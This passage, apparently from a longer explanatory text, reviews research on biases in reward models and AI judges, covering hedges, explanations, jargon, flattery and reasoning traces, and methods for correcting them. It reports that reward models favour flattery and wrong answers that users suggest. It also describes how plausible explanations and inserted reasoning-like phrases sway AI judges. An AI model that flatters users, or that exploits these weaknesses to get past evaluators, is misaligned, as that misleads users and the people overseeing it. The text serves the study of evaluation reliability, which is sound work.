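A developer can avoid that assumption by comparing two versions of one answer that differ only in the cue. For a hedge or a pronoun, changing the opening words may be enough. Adding or removing an explanation usually requires a language model, which tends to change other things too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting the answer twice. For example, a reward model might give a score of 1.0 to this carelessly typed answer: "There is normaly a fee, because ambulances carry trained staff and expensive equipment."

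1. The developer asks a language model to remove the explanation and change nothing else. It returns "There is normally a fee." It has also corrected the spelling. This version scores 0.8.
2. The developer asks the language model to add an explanation to the new version. The result has both an explanation and correct spelling, and scores 1.5.

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the explanation adds only 0.2, because the corrected spelling offsets part of its effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.7. Both have correct spelling and the same wrong answer, so neither the spelling nor the answer affects the difference. The developer can also show the two rewrites to raters. If 67% choose the one with the explanation, its effect on them is about 0.7 too.

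One pair gives a noisy estimate, so Reber and colleagues average over many. They prove that the average is correct if the accidental changes don't depend on whether the language model is adding or removing the cue, and if their effect on the score adds to the cue's. The first condition may not hold when the cue is an explanation, because a model that adds one may also make the claim sound more certain. Adding an explanation also makes the answer longer, so the pair measures the combined effect of the explanation and the extra length.

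Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to compare people with reward models. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (0.36).

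This is evidence that reward models can favor a cue that raters don't. In a sample of the training data, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because they were better in other ways. A reward model can learn to favor jargon from that small imbalance.

### Training a reward model to ignore the cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues then added altered pairs to the training data. They started with pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the label. For example, if raters preferred "It is free" to "There is normally a fee", they would add a persuasive explanation to the second answer and still label it as rejected.

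After this training, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had already favored flattery less than people did.

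The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the feature always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. A developer could balance the data by also adding the feature to winning answers, or by including two versions of the same answer, one with the feature and one without, and labeling them a tie.

Fein and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from h:

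h_new = h − α(p·h)p

Here p has length 1, p·h is the component of h in the hedging direction, and α is the share of that component to remove, so α = 1 removes all of it.

This reduced the bias against hedges in all five reward models tested. Afterward, each model preferred the plain version on questions where it could identify the right answer and the hedged version on the others, which is close to what a developer would want. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

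Other biases were harder to remove. On questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models still favored a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user suggested it. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't fix this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. The reward models also slightly favored or penalized the writing styles of particular language models, a bias the researchers expect to be hard to correct.

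### Removing too much

An explanation can help someone understand an answer, and a hedge can warn them not to rely on it. Removing the whole effect of either one on the labels also removes information about how useful the answer is.

Fein and colleagues' test of stated confidence shows this happening. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which version each reward model preferred. They then calculated the correlation between this preference and the model's ability to pick out the right answer. These are the results for three of the models as the researchers removed more of the directions associated with stated confidence:

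| Reward model | None removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal doubled the first model's correlation but took away most of the useful information in the other two. A developer therefore has to test how much to remove from each reward model.

A third version of each answer, with an empty explanation, can help separate the useful part of an explanation's effect. Suppose raters choose "It is free, because callers do not have to pay for it" over a bare "It is free" 57% of the time, and "It is free, because taxes pay for the service" over the bare answer 73% of the time. These shares correspond to effects of about 0.3 and 1.0. The first explanation is empty, so the developer can subtract 0.3 as the effect of having the form of a reason and keep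 the other 0.7 as the effect of the information in the second explanation.

That correction wouldn't catch the explanation about trained staff and expensive equipment, which has content but supports a wrong answer, so somebody still has to check the answer. A single correction also can't be right for all hedges, because a hedge should raise the score of a wrong answer and lower the score of a right one.

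### Adding reasons to the labels

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add information to labels instead of removing it. They had a language model write a rationale for each label, explaining why one answer was better than the other. They then trained a model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, and also trained it to produce the rationales:

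Loss = −ln P(label) − λ ln P(rationale, given the label)

The first term is the usual one, and λ sets the weight of the second. A rationale is meant to show which difference between the answers mattered, so that the model doesn't have to infer this from length.

The trained model's average answer length fell from 2,021 to 364 with one data set and from 2,066 to 1,299 with another. GPT-4o preferred its answers to those of a model trained without rationales more than 60% of the time. Accuracy on a set of factual questions rose by 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points.

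This could reinforce a rater's mistake, although it doesn't directly bring back the cue, since the rationales are about the labels and don't appear in the answers that raters compared. If a rater chose the wrong answer about ambulances because it sounded well reasoned, the language model still has to explain why that answer was better. It will probably write that the answer is clearer or more thorough, much as some of Wu's AI judges defended choices they hadn't made. The model being trained then learns both the wrong preference and a plausible reason for it.

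The shorter answers may also come from a new style preference. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. In the first data set, the preferred answers averaged 784 characters, so if the figure of 364 also counts characters, the model learned to write answers less than half as long as the ones it was supposed to imitate. In the second data set, the model's figure was 1,299, close to the preferred answers' 1,305.

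The content of the rationales mattered. A model trained on shuffled rationales, each attached to the wrong pair, won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original rationales. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. Neither test covers sensible-sounding rationales for wrong labels, which is the case that matters here.

### AI judges and hedges

AI judges don't get tired, and a developer can give them the correct answer to compare against. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024, published at NAACL in 2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether hedges still influence such judges. Five language models judged 2,000 answers to factual questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer provided. Each answer had a plain version, one that claimed certainty and one that hedged.

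GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one system's correct answers in the plain version but 73.7% in the hedged version. For the much smaller Llama 3 8B, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, however, accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Claims of certainty usually lowered acceptance too, but by much less.

Hedges could also reverse a comparison between models. In 58.6% of comparisons, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answer to that of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%.

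Nine people did the factual task on a sample of 100 answers, with three people judging each version. They were right 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Across all 2,000 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy was about 10 points lower for hedged answers than for plain ones. The human sample is small, but a drop that large would probably have shown up in it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that people judge by correctness and ignore hedges. That holds for people who can see the correct answer, but raters usually can't, so they may rely on hedges instead. Some of the hedges were also very strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which an AI judge might reasonably treat as a refusal.

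### AI judges and persuasive rationales

These judges are now old, but newer ones have trouble with explanations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The researchers kept each answer the same and changed only the explanation.

The judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 29.7% of those with an ordinary explanation. Arguments written with persuasion techniques had no greater effect. When given a plausible explanation, the judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect".

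The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. They became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Empty explanations made the judges slightly *less* likely to accept an answer, and explanations taken from other questions made them much less likely to. So the judges were responding to specific support for the answer, not just to text in the form of a reason. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

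More capable judges can also learn something from a reasoning trace. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had AI judges assess a small model's answers to factual questions, with and without its trace. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. The researchers report errors as shares of all answers, which convert to these shares of the wrong and right ones:

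| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with trace | Right answers rejected, without → with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning trace badly misled the weakest judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to catch most wrong answers, but also rejected nearly half of the right ones. When the traces came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted more answers. A judge that can spot errors in a weak model's reasoning may therefore still accept a strong model's mistakes.

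Tu and colleagues didn't let the judges reason before deciding. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges that reason first seem to rely less on superficial features such as length and order. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases imitating reasoning can influence these judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for this by inserting "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between two answers, which can make the second one seem more reliable.

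Instructions help some judges. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of persuasively explained wrong answers by 25% on average, and having them answer the question before judging raised it by 13%. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of 1 point for another.

Changing the question AI raters are asked can help more. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), AI judges assessed explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave high marks to 84–89% of the explanations, and their marks barely separated the useful explanations from the rest. When asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time. A weaker judge did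 so only 67% of the time. The second question works because it has a definite answer that doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds.

### Whether people and AI make different mistakes

A second rater helps only to the extent that it catches mistakes the first one misses. Suppose a person and an AI judge each accept 50 of the same 100 wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about 25, and a developer who rechecks every answer that either one rejects will catch the other 75. If the same persuasive explanations fool both, they may accept the same 50, and adding the AI judge will not catch any more wrong answers.

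Adding more AI judges does little to solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Using a different type of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for such decisions.

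People and AI judges seem to differ on some cues. Hedges barely affected people who had the correct answer but greatly affected most of the AI judges that Lee and colleagues tested. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' answer pairs, AI judges chose the more flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Having people review the answers an AI judge rejected could therefore recover good answers that it marked down for a hedge.

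Persuasive explanations are a harder case because they push people and AI raters in the same direction. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and Cai and colleagues found the same for most of their AI judges. But the experiments used different questions, so they can't show whether people and AI accept the *same* wrong answers.

An AI judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. An AI judge chosen for its agreement with experts may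 therefore differ a lot from ordinary raters, though that difference alone doesn't establish which of them is right.

A developer might use disagreement between AI judges to decide which answers people should check. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges assessed answers to riddles from many cultures. People disagreed with one another on 27% of the answers on which the judges disagreed, more than eight times the rate for the other answers. Disagreement between the judges therefore identifies difficult answers, but a single person's label is also least reliable for those answers.

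Consulting people only when the judges disagree also misses the errors that the judges share, which were about two thirds of the total. Both judges accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and this method would have recorded them all as correct.
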